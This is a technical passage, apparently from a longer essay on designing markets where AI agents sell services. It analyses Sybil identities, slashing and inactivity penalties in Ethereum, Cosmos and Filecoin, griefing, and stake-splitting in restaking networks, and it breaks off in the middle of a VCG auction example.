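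The agent's owner could open a second account and sell the same hour on a single machine twice, calling it "machine A" in the first account's sale and "machine B" in the second's. Each key signs only one sale, and the sales look just as they would if two honest sellers each owned a machine. The log shows no conflict, so there is no evidence to submit to the slashing contract.

The buyers may notice that one of them gets no service, or that both get a machine that runs at half speed. The market can then penalise one account for failing to deliver, but most systems punish such inactivity faults more lightly, and the buyer has already lost the hour.

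Casper doesn't have this weakness, even though validators are anonymous and anyone can run several. A principal with two validators can have one vote for each branch without breaking a rule, but it gains little because votes are weighted by stake and each validator adds only its own coins to the branch it supports. The overlap in the accountable-safety proof is measured in coins, and the ledger shows that no coin is in two accounts.

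An hour of computation exists outside the ledger, and only the seller's own description of the machine links it to the sale. A seller with two accounts can therefore describe the same machine twice and sell the same hour twice. Making each hour a token that only one account can own at a time would not prevent this, because the owner could register the machine twice and receive two tokens.

### Tying the promise to the resource

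A market can close this gap if it can check the resource directly, without identifying who owns each account. The best-known example is Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files.

A Filecoin client who wants a file to survive a disk failure may pay for ten copies. A dishonest provider could open ten accounts, store the file once, and use that copy to pass the storage checks on every account. No account's claims would contradict each other. Filecoin's designers developed *proof of replication* to prevent this fraud.

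The provider has to encode each copy before storing it, using a label specific to that account and unit of storage. Ten copies of one file therefore become ten different blocks of data, and the provider cannot use one in place of another. The encoding is deliberately slow, taking hours for a full unit. Extra machines do not speed it up much because each step needs the result of earlier ones.

The provider then publishes a hash of the encoded data and a short cryptographic proof that the data correctly encodes the file. About once a day after that, the network picks random positions in the encoded data, and the provider has roughly half an hour to prove that it still has the pieces at those positions. A provider that kept only the original file would have to encode it again to answer, and would miss the deadline. To pass all ten tests, it needs disk space for ten copies, so cheating would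 save it no space.

In Filecoin, a hidden conflict between accounts therefore shows up as a missed deadline, and the network can penalise each account for its own failure without knowing that one person owns all ten. This is the kind of storage test Douceur considered, except that somebody has paid to keep the data that fills the disk.

Proof of replication does not show that the copies are in different places or have different owners. All of them could be in one building and be destroyed by the same fire. The method also depends on encoding taking longer than the response deadline, so much faster hardware would weaken it. Honest providers have to do the slow encoding too.

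A sale of computation is harder to tie to one machine than a sale of storage. A market could send each of the two accounts one of Douceur's puzzles at the same moment during the hour, and an owner with one machine would fail to solve at least one puzzle. But the puzzles interrupt the work that the buyers are paying for, whereas a storage test reads the data that the client wants kept. Solving a puzzle at 14:10 also does not show that the machine was working for the buyer at 14:20. The cheat could rent a second machine for the few seconds of the test, or own a machine fast enough to solve both puzzles. A chip that signs messages with a key from its manufacturer would tie a sale to one machine more firmly, but the market would then rely on the manufacturer as its authority.

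Many services that agents sell have no physical limit to measure. An agent that translates documents by calling a language model can rent more capacity whenever orders come in, so two accounts with the same owner may both deliver, and a market that capped each owner at one account would turn away honest work. Exclusive promises are the hardest case. An agent can sell a price forecast to two buyers under two names and tell each that nobody else will have it. Both buyers receive the file they ordered, and no test of the seller's disk or processor can check whether anyone else has a copy.

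## How is inactivity punished?

An owner who sells the same machine hour twice under two names may fail to deliver to one of the buyers, and the market can then punish only the inactivity. Inactivity is harder to prove than equivocation because a seller that sends nothing leaves no signed message as evidence.

When a buyer reports that no answer arrived, a third party cannot tell what happened. The seller may have crashed or walked away, the network may have lost the message, or the buyer may have the answer and be lying to get its money back.

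### Who went silent?

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, studied this problem among validators. A dishonest validator can ignore some of the others, which prevents them from making progress. It behaves normally towards the rest, so they see it as honest. Cheng and colleagues proved that when up to f validators may be dishonest, an outsider cannot tell whether one dishonest validator is ignoring f honest ones or f dishonest validators are falsely accusing an honest one.

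A complaint from f validators is therefore never enough to justify a penalty. Requiring just one more accuser is risky too, because networks lose messages. With 2% of messages lost, a threshold of f + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest validators. Cheng and colleagues require accusations from more than half of all validators, which reduced the figure to 0.002%. In their example with 31 validators, an attacker can still ignore ten honest ones indefinitely without punishment, and faces an accusation only if it ignores an eleventh.

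Proving who caused the whole system to stall is also difficult. *Babylon* (2022) showed that no blockchain secured by stakes can provide this proof without additional trust assumptions, even if messages always arrive within a known time. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) found that the proof becomes possible if fewer than half of the validators are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half of the time.

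In their method, validators name the ones they blame in each period without progress. While the network is working, a majority never blames an honest validator. So if the network worked in more than half of these periods, any validator that a majority blamed in more than half of them must be dishonest. This simple rule can miss culprits, so the full method also selects which periods to count. Proof of equivocation needs neither of the two conditions, and can work even if all but two validators are dishonest.

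*SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint family of blockchain protocols, points out that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden count validators rather than voting power. In an open market, a principal could open enough accounts to form a majority and convict any honest seller. To prevent this, the market would have to weight accusations by stake.

A job with one buyer and one seller has no majority to decide who failed to act, but a ledger can provide the evidence. The buyer posts the input there, and the seller posts the answer before a deadline, encrypted so that only the buyer can read it. The contract can then determine which of them was late, but not why. A seller might have had a power cut, or the ledger might have been too congested to accept the answer in time.

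### Griefing

*Griefing* means making another participant lose money at some cost to oneself. The *griefing factor* is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's cost, so if an attacker spends 10 to make a rival lose 50, the factor is 5.

Penalties for silence allow griefing whenever the market cannot tell who is at fault. Suppose a market without a ledger fines the seller 50 and the buyer 10 each time they disagree about a delivery. A buyer who lies loses 10 and makes the seller lose 50, a griefing factor of 5. A seller who withholds the answer loses 50 and makes the buyer lose 10, a factor of 0.2. If the market swaps the fines, the seller gains the advantage. Each factor is the inverse of the other, so they cannot both be below 1, and equal fines, which make both factors 1, are the best compromise.

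Griefing can also be profitable in the long run. *Discouragement Attacks*, a paper on staking, considers an attacker who controls just over half of the validators and reduces the income of the others to zero, for example by keeping their votes off the ledger. With no reason to stay, the others leave, and the attacker then collects all of the rewards instead of about half.

### Ethereum's missed votes and inactivity leak

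An Ethereum validator votes once per *epoch*, a period of 6.4 minutes. Figment puts the penalty for a missed vote at roughly 0.000007 ETH. At that rate, a day offline costs a validator with 32 ETH about 0.0016 ETH, or 0.005% of its stake, as well as the rewards it would have earned. A year offline would cost it a little under 2%.

Ethereum can be this lenient because the other validators can finalise blocks without the missing one. If validators with more than a third of the stake are missing, however, no checkpoint can get the two-thirds majority it needs. After more than four epochs without finalisation, the network enters an emergency state called the *inactivity leak*, which Buterin and Griffith first proposed for Casper. The leak shrinks the stakes of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake.

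Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses during a leak and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes on time. If s is the score and B the validator's balance, it loses

s × B ÷ (4 × 2²⁴)

in each epoch. Since the score itself keeps rising, the total loss after t epochs is roughly t² × B ÷ 2²⁵. Doubling the time offline therefore quadruples the loss. The constant 2²⁴ dates from Ethereum's *Bellatrix* specification, which describes it as the final, maximum-security value, and the Eth2 Book still gave it as the current one in January 2026.

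Suppose validators with 40% of all stake go offline at once and stay offline. If each started with 32 ETH, the formula (adjusted for the shrinking balance) gives these losses per validator:

| Time offline | Loss from the leak | Ordinary missed-vote penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 ETH | 0.002 ETH |
| 7 days | 2.3 ETH | 0.01 ETH |
| 14 days | 8 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

After about 14 days, the absent validators have lost a quarter of their stake, so their 40 parts have become 30. The 60 parts still voting are now two thirds of the remaining 90, so finalisation resumes. A validator that stays offline keeps losing stake for almost five more days, a little over 2 ETH in total, while its score falls back to zero. The Eth2 Book says this is intentional because stopping at exactly two thirds would let the network stall again as soon as a few more validators left.

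Under the original rules, the penalty grew at the same rate for everyone, whatever their individual records. In Vitalik Buterin's example, if a leak took 40% from validators that were completely offline, one that performed 90% of its duties would still lose 4%. The individual scores fixed this. A validator that votes at least 80% of the time now keeps its score close to zero, because four successful votes cancel one miss.

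Validators who keep voting earn nothing for their votes during a leak. Otherwise, an attacker could start a leak by blocking its rivals' votes, then collect rewards while those rivals lost their stakes.

If a network failure split the validators into two groups, each group would extend its own branch of the chain. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) notes that an honest validator active on one branch counts as inactive on the other. Both branches could eventually finalise, leaving two permanent ledgers. Ethereum's designers accepted this outcome for failures that nobody can repair within a few weeks.

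The first leak on the main network came in May 2023, when finalisation was late for nine epochs, about an hour. A validator that was offline throughout would have lost around 0.0001 ETH, so the episode is weak evidence of how operators would behave in a long leak.

### Cosmos Hub and Filecoin

The Cosmos Hub, another blockchain with staked validators, suspends absent ones instead of charging them for each missed vote. A validator must sign at least 5% of the last 10,000 blocks. At the Hub's assumed rate of 4.36 million blocks a year, it can be offline for about 19 hours before breaking this rule. It then loses 0.01% of its stake and goes to "jail", where it can't vote or earn for at least ten minutes.

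A validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses 5% of its stake, 500 times the penalty for inactivity. According to Cosmos, the Hub slashes a validator only once for this, so that one whose misconfigured machine signs many old blocks twice doesn't lose 5% for each block. Explorers.Guru, a site that displays blockchain data, listed the percentages when the Hub was running version 15 of its software, and documentation from the infrastructure company InfStones lists the same ones. The Hub may have changed them since.

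The listed policy of Cronos, a blockchain that uses the same slashing software, is even milder. A validator that signs fewer than half of the last 10,000 blocks is suspended for eight hours and loses only the income it would have earned. None of its stake is taken for downtime, or even for double-signing.

Filecoin's clients depend on particular providers to keep particular files, so its penalties for absence are higher. Filecoin's *Slashing* sets a fault fee of 3.51 days of expected rewards for each day that a *sector*, a unit of storage, is offline. To spare honest providers with short outages, the network charges no fee when a sector first misses a test, and none afterwards if the provider restores the sector by a later testing period. If a sector stays offline too long, the network terminates it and returns the client's unspent payments.

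A provider can also terminate a sector voluntarily, for a fee. *Motivation and design goals for termination fees* argues that quitting should cost at least as much as one fault fee, because otherwise a provider could quit to avoid paying for a fault. The older rules in Filecoin's *Sector Faults* capped the termination fee at 90 days of rewards. In *Discussion*, Shyam, Vik and Tom warned that falling rewards and deposits could weaken the incentive to keep a sector going. For example, if deposits fall far enough, a provider can save money by quitting and starting again with a smaller deposit.

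Filecoin (2025) replaced the old calculation of the fee for quitting with a fixed 8.5% of the initial deposit, with exceptions for very young sectors and unusual cases. Suppose one day's reward is 0.1% of the deposit. Each day offline then costs 0.351% of the deposit, so quitting costs about as much as 24 days of fault fees. If we ignore future earnings, a provider that expects repairs to take longer than 24 days would do better to quit.

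*FIPs Hub*, Filecoin TLDR's list of recent changes to the network, includes a proposal to redirect a growing share of rewards towards services with paying customers. Filecoin measures fault fees in days of reward, so the proposal could affect the penalty for being offline even if nobody intended it to. Nothing on the list directly alters the fault or termination fees.

### Walking away from a job

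A seller in an agent market usually has no duty to be online until it accepts a job. Accepting gives it an *option*, meaning it can decide later, when it knows more, whether to do the work or walk away. This option is free under ERC-8183, which takes no stake from the seller.

In the running example, the seller accepts a job for 100 and expects to spend 80 on it. Before the seller starts, another buyer offers 150 for the same amount of work, and the seller has time for only one job. It would earn 20 by keeping its promise and 70 by walking away, so a flat penalty for abandonment must exceed 50 to keep it on the first job.

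The penalty has to exceed what the option is worth when a better offer arrives, not its average value beforehand. If the chance of a better offer is 30%, the option is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 when the seller accepts the first job. But when the offer arrives, the seller can pay a penalty of 15 and still earn 55 from the new job. An offer of 200 would require a penalty of more than 100, and no fixed amount is enough for every possible offer.

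A market's designers may not want to prevent every departure, though. If the delay costs the first buyer 30, the contract could pay that buyer 30 from the seller's stake. The seller would then leave only if it gained more than the buyer lost, and the buyer would be no worse off.

Inactivity is easy to detect if both sides use the ledger, because a contract can check every deadline. The stake reserved for this fault therefore only has to equal the penalty.

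### Reserved and dormant capacity

A competitor can use the same option against other sellers. Suppose it poses as a buyer, reserves ten hours on a rival's machine and cancels at the last minute. If the rival would have made a profit of 20 an hour, it loses 200. If the market refunds reservations in full, the attacker loses almost nothing, so the griefing factor is very large.

A non-refundable reservation fee of 10 an hour, paid to the machine's owner, would reduce the owner's loss to 100 and cost the attacker 100, a factor of 1. At 20 an hour, the owner would lose nothing, but the attacker might still break even if all ten customers came to it instead and each brought it a profit of 20. The fee would have to be higher than 20 for the attacker to lose money even then, but honest buyers who had to cancel would pay more than the harm they caused.

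A seller that registers and then does nothing has broken no promise, so the market has no obvious reason to slash its stake, but it still wastes the time of buyers who contact it. The market could ask sellers for a signed message every day and hide those that don't reply, much as the Cosmos Hub suspends absent validators. This would filter out abandoned accounts, but one program could send the daily message for thousands of accounts that will never do any work.

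### Abandoning only the bad jobs

When identities are cheap, a principal can spread its reservations over many accounts and abandon only the ones that turn out badly. Suppose a seller learns the true cost of a job only after accepting it, when the buyer sends the input. Half of the jobs cost 50 and half cost 110, so the average is still 80. At a price of 100, the seller earns 50 on each easy job and loses 10 on each hard one.

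An honest seller that completes five jobs of each kind earns 200. If the market forgives an account's first abandoned job but imposes a large penalty for every further one, a seller with one account can abandon one hard job and earn 210. A principal that accepts the ten jobs through ten accounts, one job per account, can abandon all five hard jobs without penalty and earn 250. Five of its accounts also keep perfect records, which may attract more buyers.

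Suspension has a similar weakness. If the market suspends the five accounts that abandoned their jobs, the principal can send its next jobs to the other five. A charge of more than 10 for every abandoned job, including the first, would remove the advantage however many accounts the principal used. But it would also penalise a seller who abandoned a job only because of a power cut.

### Harsh or mild penalties?

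The argument for harsh penalties is that a contract cannot distinguish a seller with a broken machine from one that left for a better customer. If the market excuses outages, every seller that abandons a job will claim to have had one. Penalties also give sellers a reason to become more reliable. Suppose outages affect 2% of jobs, and a backup that costs 1 per job would prevent them all. Each outage costs the seller its profit of 20 plus the penalty, so the backup pays for itself only if the penalty is at least 30.

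Very large penalties mostly hurt honest sellers. At the same outage rate, a penalty of 50 costs a seller an average of 1 per job, while a penalty of 500 costs it 10, half of its profit. The larger penalty also makes griefing more attractive, because an attacker who knocks a rival offline for an hour does ten times as much damage.

A harsh penalty for silence can even encourage fabrication. Consider a seller whose machine fails just before the deadline on a job with the fee in escrow. It can say nothing and pay a penalty P, or invent an answer. If the checks catch half of all inventions and the market slashes the whole stake S, the invented answer earns 100 half the time and loses S the other half. Silence is the better choice only if

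S ≥ 100 + 2P.

A stake of 100 is enough if there is no penalty for silence, but a penalty of 50 raises the required stake to 200. Under escrow, a stake of 60 was sufficient, assuming the seller could do the work.

Backups are also risky, because the old copy may still be signing when the new one starts. If downtime costs little and conflicting signatures cost a lot, as on the Cosmos Hub, an operator who is unsure whether the old copy has stopped is better off staying offline until they have checked.

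Copies of one agent can also fail together, for instance when the company that hosts their language model has an outage. A penalty that grew with the number of absent sellers, like Ethereum's leak, would then punish sellers most heavily for an outage at their shared supplier. Ethereum needs its leak because absent validators can prevent everyone else from finalising anything. A late translation usually harms only the buyer who ordered it, so a penalty based on that buyer's loss makes more sense for most jobs. But if a panel of staked checkers has to approve answers by a two-thirds vote, absent checkers could hold up every job, and the market would need some way to reduce their share of the vote.

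## Does splitting a stake reduce the penalty?

If a market forgives each account's first abandoned job, a principal gains by spreading its jobs over many accounts. Under some slashing rules, a principal can similarly lower its penalty by dividing its stake among accounts. Whether this works depends on how the penalty grows with the stake and whether all of the principal's accounts take part in the fault.

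Suppose first that they all do. In one case, a validator with 1,000 at stake casts a forbidden vote. In another, ten validators with the same owner and 100 each all cast it. Votes count in proportion to stake, so the harm is the same. The total penalty may not be:

| Penalty on each guilty account | One account with 1,000 | Ten accounts with 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its stake | 100 | 100 |
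| The square of its stake ÷ 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% of its stake plus a fixed 10 | 110 | 200 |

A fixed-percentage penalty is identity-invariant because the penalties on ten small accounts add up to the penalty on one large account with the same total stake. If the penalty grows with the square of the stake, an owner who splits the stake equally across ten accounts reduces the total penalty to a tenth. A designer might choose a squared penalty because large validators can do more harm, but the owner of a large validator can reduce it by running many small ones. Ethereum's correlation penalty also rises with the size of an attack, but it depends on the total stake slashed, so opening more accounts does not lower it.

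A penalty that grows more slowly than the stake encourages principals to merge their accounts rather than split them. Splitting and merging leave the total penalty unchanged only if the penalty on a stake of a + b equals the penalty on a plus the penalty on b, for all amounts a and b. If the penalty depends only on the account's own stake, a fixed percentage of that stake is the only rule that meets this condition.

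The market could also charge for opening an account. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study markets where a new identity costs some amount c. They note that economists who design markets usually treat c as infinite without saying so, while research on Sybil attacks often assumes it is zero.

A moderate fee per account reduces splitting but does not end it. With the squared penalty and a fee of 4 per account, a cheat with 1,000 to stake pays least by using five accounts, which cost 20 in penalties and 20 in fees, compared with 104 in total for one account. A fee above 50 would make one account the cheapest choice.

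### Keeping part of the stake out of the attack

A fixed percentage penalty no longer protects the market if the attacker keeps some of its accounts out of the attack. Suppose an attack needs 100 ETH of stake, the attacker has 200 ETH, and the rule takes the whole stake of every guilty validator. An attacker with one validator loses 200 ETH. If it splits the stake equally between two validators and attacks with only one, it loses 100 ETH.

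This example comes from *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025). In restaking, one stake secures several services at once, each of which can slash it. The services include *bridges*, which move assets between blockchains, and *oracles*, which bring in outside data such as prices. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) puts the total stake in restaking networks at over $20 billion.

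In the model that Chitra and colleagues use, a group of validators attacks one or more services. The attack is *feasible* if the group holds a large enough share of the stake behind each service it attacks. The required share is the service's *threshold*. The attack is *profitable* if the proceeds exceed what the group loses. In the basic version, the attackers lose their entire stake, so the proceeds must exceed that amount.

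Suppose one validator provides the whole stake of 1 behind a service, and an attack requires two thirds of that stake and brings in 1.1. If the validator attacks with a single account, it loses its stake of 1 and makes a profit of 0.1. If it first moves a third of the stake to another account and attacks with the rest, it loses only 0.67 and makes a profit of 0.43. The idle account keeps its stake and can go on earning fees from other services.

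Chitra and colleagues call an attack *Type I* when only one of the attacker's accounts takes part and *Type II* when more than one does. They looked for slashing rules under which splitting a stake would not be profitable in either case.

### Slashing only what the attack needed

One way to make withholding pointless is to slash only the stake that the attack needed. Under the rule that Chitra and colleagues call *marginal*, each attacker loses its stake minus its group's surplus. A group is all the attackers that target the same services, and its surplus is the stake it holds beyond what the attack needed from it.

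In the main example, three validators attack two services, such as a bridge and an oracle. Validator A stakes 1 and attacks the bridge, B stakes 1.5 and attacks both, and C stakes 1 and attacks the oracle. Honest validators bring the total stake behind each service to 3.5. The threshold is two thirds of that stake, or 2.33, for the bridge and half, or 1.75, for the oracle.

Since A contributes 1 at the bridge, the attack needs 1.33 from B there. At the oracle it needs only 0.75 from B. The marginal rule uses the larger figure, so B has a surplus of 0.17 and loses 1.33. B would still lose 1.33 if it moved the surplus to an idle account.

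Attacking through several accounts reduces the penalty. If B splits its stake of 1.5 into accounts of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, each account loses its stake minus the surplus of 0.17. The losses are 0.33, 0.58 and 0.08, or 0.99 in total. With nine equal accounts, each would hold about 0.17, the same as the surplus, and B would lose nothing.

### Taking the same fraction from every attacker

The *multiplicative* rule takes the same fraction of stake from every attacker at a service. The fraction is the stake the attack needed divided by the stake the attackers used. If an attack needed 100 and the attackers used 125, each loses 80% of its stake, and together they lose 100. Splitting an account into several that all attack does not change the total penalty, because each still loses 80%.

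Whether withholding pays depends on how the attackers share the proceeds. Chitra and colleagues assume that they share them in proportion to the stake each one used. Let π be the proceeds from one service, T the stake needed to attack it, x the stake that one attacker uses and R the stake that the others use. That attacker's net gain is

(π − T) × x ÷ (x + R).

If the proceeds exceed T, the attacker's gain rises with x, so it does best to use its whole stake. Withholding part of the stake lowers its penalty, but lowers its share of the proceeds by more.

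A validator that attacks two services loses the higher of the two fractions of its stake. In the example, the fractions are 0.932 at the bridge and 0.7 at the oracle, so B loses 0.932 × 1.5 = 1.398. If B moves 0.1 to an idle account, the bridge's fraction rises to about 0.97, but B loses only 1.36 because it has less stake exposed. A loses more, because the total penalty at the bridge stays the same and A now bears a larger part of it.

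B gives up more than the 0.04 it saves. In an appendix, Chitra and colleagues suppose that each service yields 2. With its full stake, B receives 60% of the total of 4, or 2.40. With a stake of 1.4, it receives 58.3%, or 2.33, so its net gain falls from 1.00 to 0.97. Withholding would leave B better off only if the two services together yielded less than 2.33, in which case B would do better not to attack.

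Withholding stake can still be profitable under the multiplicative rule in other cases. Suppose two validators with 10 each jointly attack a bridge, which requires 15 in stake and yields 10. Each also attacks a different oracle alone, and each oracle attack requires 5 and yields 12. At full stake, each validator loses 75% of its 10 and makes 5 + 12 − 7.5 = 9.5. If one of them withholds half its stake, it receives a third of the bridge's proceeds and loses all 5 that it used, so it makes 3.33 + 12 − 5 = 10.33. It makes more because it still gets all the proceeds from its oracle, while the other validator pays more of the penalty for the bridge.

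### The impossibility theorem

Chitra and colleagues argue that every rule of this kind must fail somewhere. They ask a slashing rule to meet three conditions, or axioms:

- *Identity invariance*: dividing a stake among accounts that all behave in the same way does not change the total penalty.
- *Feasibility restoration*: after slashing, the stake the attackers have left at each attacked service is no more than the threshold.
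- *Non-exploitative bounds*: no attacker loses more than its stake, and no attacker gains from being slashed.

According to the theorem, no rule that meets all three conditions can remove the incentive for both Type I and Type II splitting in every attack.

The multiplicative rule meets the feasibility axiom only if the attackers used no more than twice the stake they needed. It takes the amount the attack needed and leaves the rest. If the threshold for an attack is 100 and the attackers used 300, they keep 200, which is twice the threshold. The condition always holds if the threshold is at least one half, as it is for both services in the main example.

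The proof in the appendix starts from Type II splitting. If a rule gives each account an allowance, an attacker can collect it many times by opening more accounts. Chitra and colleagues conclude that a rule must be identity-invariant to prevent this, which is too strong because a surcharge on each guilty account would also discourage it. This does not affect the theorem, which assumes identity invariance.

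The proof then considers an attacker that uses a stake of x at two services and pays the higher of their slashing fractions, λ. Its net gain is

π₁ × x ÷ (x + R₁) + π₂ × x ÷ (x + R₂) − λ × x,

where π₁ and π₂ are the proceeds and R₁ and R₂ are the stakes of the other attackers. Withholding a little stake pays if λ is larger than the extra proceeds that the last unit of stake brings in. The other attackers have enough stake to keep the attack feasible, so it still succeeds.

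Suppose the attacker has 10, the other attackers have 10 at each service, each service yields 8, and λ is one half. With its full stake, the attacker receives 8 and loses 5, so it makes 3. If it withholds 1 and λ stays the same, it receives 7.58 and loses 4.5, so it makes 3.08.

This proof has two problems. It assumes that the attacker pays the higher fraction, which does not follow from the three axioms, so it covers only one family of rules. It also requires large proceeds at one of the services, although large proceeds make withholding less attractive. If one service in the example yields 28 instead of 8, withholding 1 saves 0.5 in penalties but costs 0.95 in proceeds. Chitra and colleagues left the proof unchanged in a version for a 2026 workshop.

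The theorem is nevertheless correct, and a simpler example proves it. Suppose one principal owns the entire stake of 300 behind a service, and an attack requires only 100. If the principal attacks with all 300, the feasibility axiom requires the rule to slash at least 200. If it moves 100 to a separate account and attacks with that, it can lose at most 100, and the proceeds are the same. Withholding the other 200 therefore saves it at least 100 under any rule that meets the feasibility axiom and the bounds, even one that gives up identity invariance.

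This argument works only for thresholds below one half. For a single service with a higher threshold, the multiplicative rule meets all three axioms and leaves no reason for either kind of splitting, as long as attackers share the proceeds in proportion to stake. The theorem therefore shows that no rule works everywhere, but one may still work for a particular market.

The theorem concerns whether an attacker can lower its penalty, not whether the attack is profitable. The lower penalty may still exceed the proceeds. If an attack on one service needs 100 of stake and yields 90, the attacker loses money under the multiplicative rule however it divides its funds. To estimate a deterrent safely, a designer should count only the stake that an attacker has to expose, even if the attacker owns much more.

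### Splitting in random networks

Splitting a stake across accounts also gives an attacker more attempts, but each has less stake behind it. Chitra and colleagues studied this in random networks, where chance decides which validators secure which services. In their model, each of the attacker's accounts picks a service at random and succeeds if its stake meets the threshold there.

In a *homogeneous* network, every validator is equally likely to secure every service. Chitra and colleagues claim that splitting a stake in such a network always lowers the chance of at least one success, because each attempt becomes less likely to succeed and the extra attempts don't make up for it.

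They then divide the services into two groups, or blocks. In their numerical example, there are 60 other validators with a stake of 1 each. A high-security service attracts each of them with a probability of 30%, or 18 on average, and has a threshold of two thirds. A low-security service attracts each with a probability of 2%, or 1.2 on average, and has a threshold of one half. An attacker with a stake of 3 is equally likely to pick either type. With one account, it succeeds 47.6% of the time, but if it splits the stake into two accounts of 1.5, at least one succeeds 51.6% of the time.

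Splitting helps in the example because it gives the attacker a second attempt if one account picks a high-security service. Chitra and colleagues instead say that a divided stake can suit both types of service, but neither a stake of 3 nor one of 1.5 has any real chance against a high-security service. If the attacker could choose its targets, it would succeed 95% of the time with one account attacking a low-security service, and 85% of the time with two accounts attacking different low-security services. Limiting each account to one target is also an odd assumption for restaking, where one account can attack several services with the same stake.

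The claim about homogeneous networks is too broad. Its proof assumes that the chance of success levels off as the stake grows, but then uses an inequality that holds for curves that get steeper. The claim also fails with the numbers from the two-block example. Suppose all services are low-security and the attacker has a stake of 1.3. Under the formula Chitra and colleagues use, a single account succeeds 54% of the time, while at least one of three equal accounts succeeds 56% of the time. The claim is more plausible for well-secured services, where a small account has almost no chance.

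### Approval, pooled proceeds and caps

Chitra and colleagues discuss some ways to make splitting less attractive. A service could limit how many accounts an attacker uses there by approving each new validator before it takes part. But the attacker could divide its stake among other services that had already approved it, so the theorem would still apply. Approval also helps only if the service can tell when two applicants have the same owner, and an open market doesn't provide that information.

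If attackers pooled what they took from every service before dividing it, they would have less reason to withhold stake, because an attacker that did so would lose part of its share of the whole pool. But a market cannot control how attackers divide what they steal, and they might choose a method that makes withholding more attractive. Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen if the smallest group able to carry out the attack takes everything.

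A cap could also limit the fraction of a stake that a service can slash. This would protect honest validators from a faulty service, but it would weaken the deterrent. In the main example, a cap of 50% would reduce B's loss from 1.398 to 0.75. Chitra and colleagues warn that caps can also bring back the incentive for Type II splitting.

### Safety margins

The more an attack's cost exceeds its proceeds, the more room there is for error. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, studied how large this margin, called *overcollateralisation*, needs to be. They were concerned about a chain reaction in which validators lose some stake by accident, the loss makes an attack profitable, and that attack destroys more stake, which makes another attack profitable.

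Durvasula and Roughgarden found that if every possible attack costs at least 10% more than it yields, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake cannot lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, point out that the margin a service needs under this condition can depend on any number of other services. Durvasula and Roughgarden also give local versions of their result for one service or a group of services.

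Durvasula and Roughgarden assume that attacking validators lose their whole stake, so splitting a stake can eliminate the margin. Suppose a single validator provides the entire stake of 110 behind a service, and an attack would yield 100 and require two thirds of the stake. The only possible attack costs 110, which is 10% more than it yields. If the validator splits its stake and attacks with just enough to reach the threshold, it loses about 73 and makes a net profit of about 27. The margin is reliable only if the designer calculates it as though every validator had already split its stake in the most damaging way.

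### Stakes that stretch

Bar-Zur and Eyal assume from the outset that a validator can attack with only part of its stake. In their *elastic* networks, a validator promises an amount to each service, and the promises can add up to more than its stake. If one service slashes it, the remaining stake stretches to cover the other promises as far as possible. For example, if a validator with a stake of 5 loses 3 to one service, it can still back each of the others with up to 2.

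Bar-Zur and Eyal show that some elastic networks can keep every remaining service fully backed after one fails, using less total stake than separate stakes for each service would require. Validators that must commit a whole account to each service cannot achieve this, even if they divide their stakes among many accounts.

An attacker in an elastic network loses the sum of the amounts it uses at each service, up to its total stake, so it does not need to keep the rest of its stake in an idle account to protect it. Chitra and colleagues note that Bar-Zur and Eyal did not analyse when splitting a stake would give an attacker an advantage, but the limit on losses creates such an advantage.

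Suppose a validator with a stake of 10 promises 8 to a bridge and 8 to an oracle, and an attacker needs 5 to attack either service. If the validator attacks both, it loses 5 + 5 = 10. Now suppose it splits its stake into two accounts of 5. One promises 5 to each service and the other promises 3 to each, so both services still have promises of 8. The first account can attack both services by itself, using 5 at each, but it has only 5 to lose. If each attack yields 3, the validator gains 6 in total, so it loses 4 overall with one account and makes a profit of 1 with two.

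According to Bar-Zur and Eyal, EigenLayer has proposed a revised design in which a validator's promises cannot add up to more than its stake. Separate money would then back each promise, so this trick would save nothing. But the services would lose the benefits of sharing a stake, and Bar-Zur and Eyal argue that careful reuse of stake can make the whole network more secure.

### From validators to sellers

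These results do not carry over directly to a market where agents sell services. A validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, so dividing the stake also divides the harm each account can do. An invented answer does the same harm whether the seller has 1,600 at stake or 160. So even a fixed-percentage penalty is not identity-invariant for a seller, who can split its stake across accounts and lose less for each invented answer.

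In the running example, with advance payment and a detection rate of one half, a detected fabrication must cost the seller 160. If the market slashes 10% of the stake, an account with 1,600 loses 160, which is just enough. If the seller splits the 1,600 equally among ten accounts and fabricates the answer through one of them, that account loses only 16 if caught, or an average of 8 per fabrication.

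The market can avoid this by basing the penalty on the job. It could take 160 for every proven fabrication of an answer that sells for 100, whatever the size of the account. Splitting the stake would then not reduce the penalty, provided each account had 160 available for every open job. Penalties that rise with each fault on an account's record would bring the problem back, for the same reason that forgiving a first offence would.

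A single seller also needs no minimum share of the market's stake to cheat. Slashing therefore has no threshold to restore, so the feasibility axiom has no clear meaning and the impossibility theorem does not apply. But withholding can be more attractive to sellers than to validators, because a seller's payment usually does not depend on how much it has at stake. In the main example, B gave up more in proceeds than it saved in penalties, whereas a seller that keeps most of its money in idle accounts still receives the full 100 for its answer.

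The validator results apply more closely to a panel of staked checkers that approves answers by a two-thirds vote weighted by stake. A principal would need enough stake to win the vote, and might have to share a bribe with other checkers. If it had more stake than the vote required, it could approve a false answer with some of its accounts and vote honestly with the rest, which would keep their stakes and good records.

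## What can duplicate identities gain that slashing does not reach?

Every penalty described so far depends on a proven fault, such as conflicting signatures, a missed deadline or a false answer. But a principal with several identities can profit while each of them does what it promised. The identities can bid against strangers in an auction and pay what they owe, or buy from one another and leave good reviews. A larger stake does not deter any of this, because there is no fault to report.

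### Two names in one auction

Imagine that a market auctions the same hour on two machines, and some buyers can use the machines only as a pair. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction* is the textbook method for such sales. Bidders state what they would pay for each machine and for the pair, and the auction chooses the allocation with the highest total bids. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

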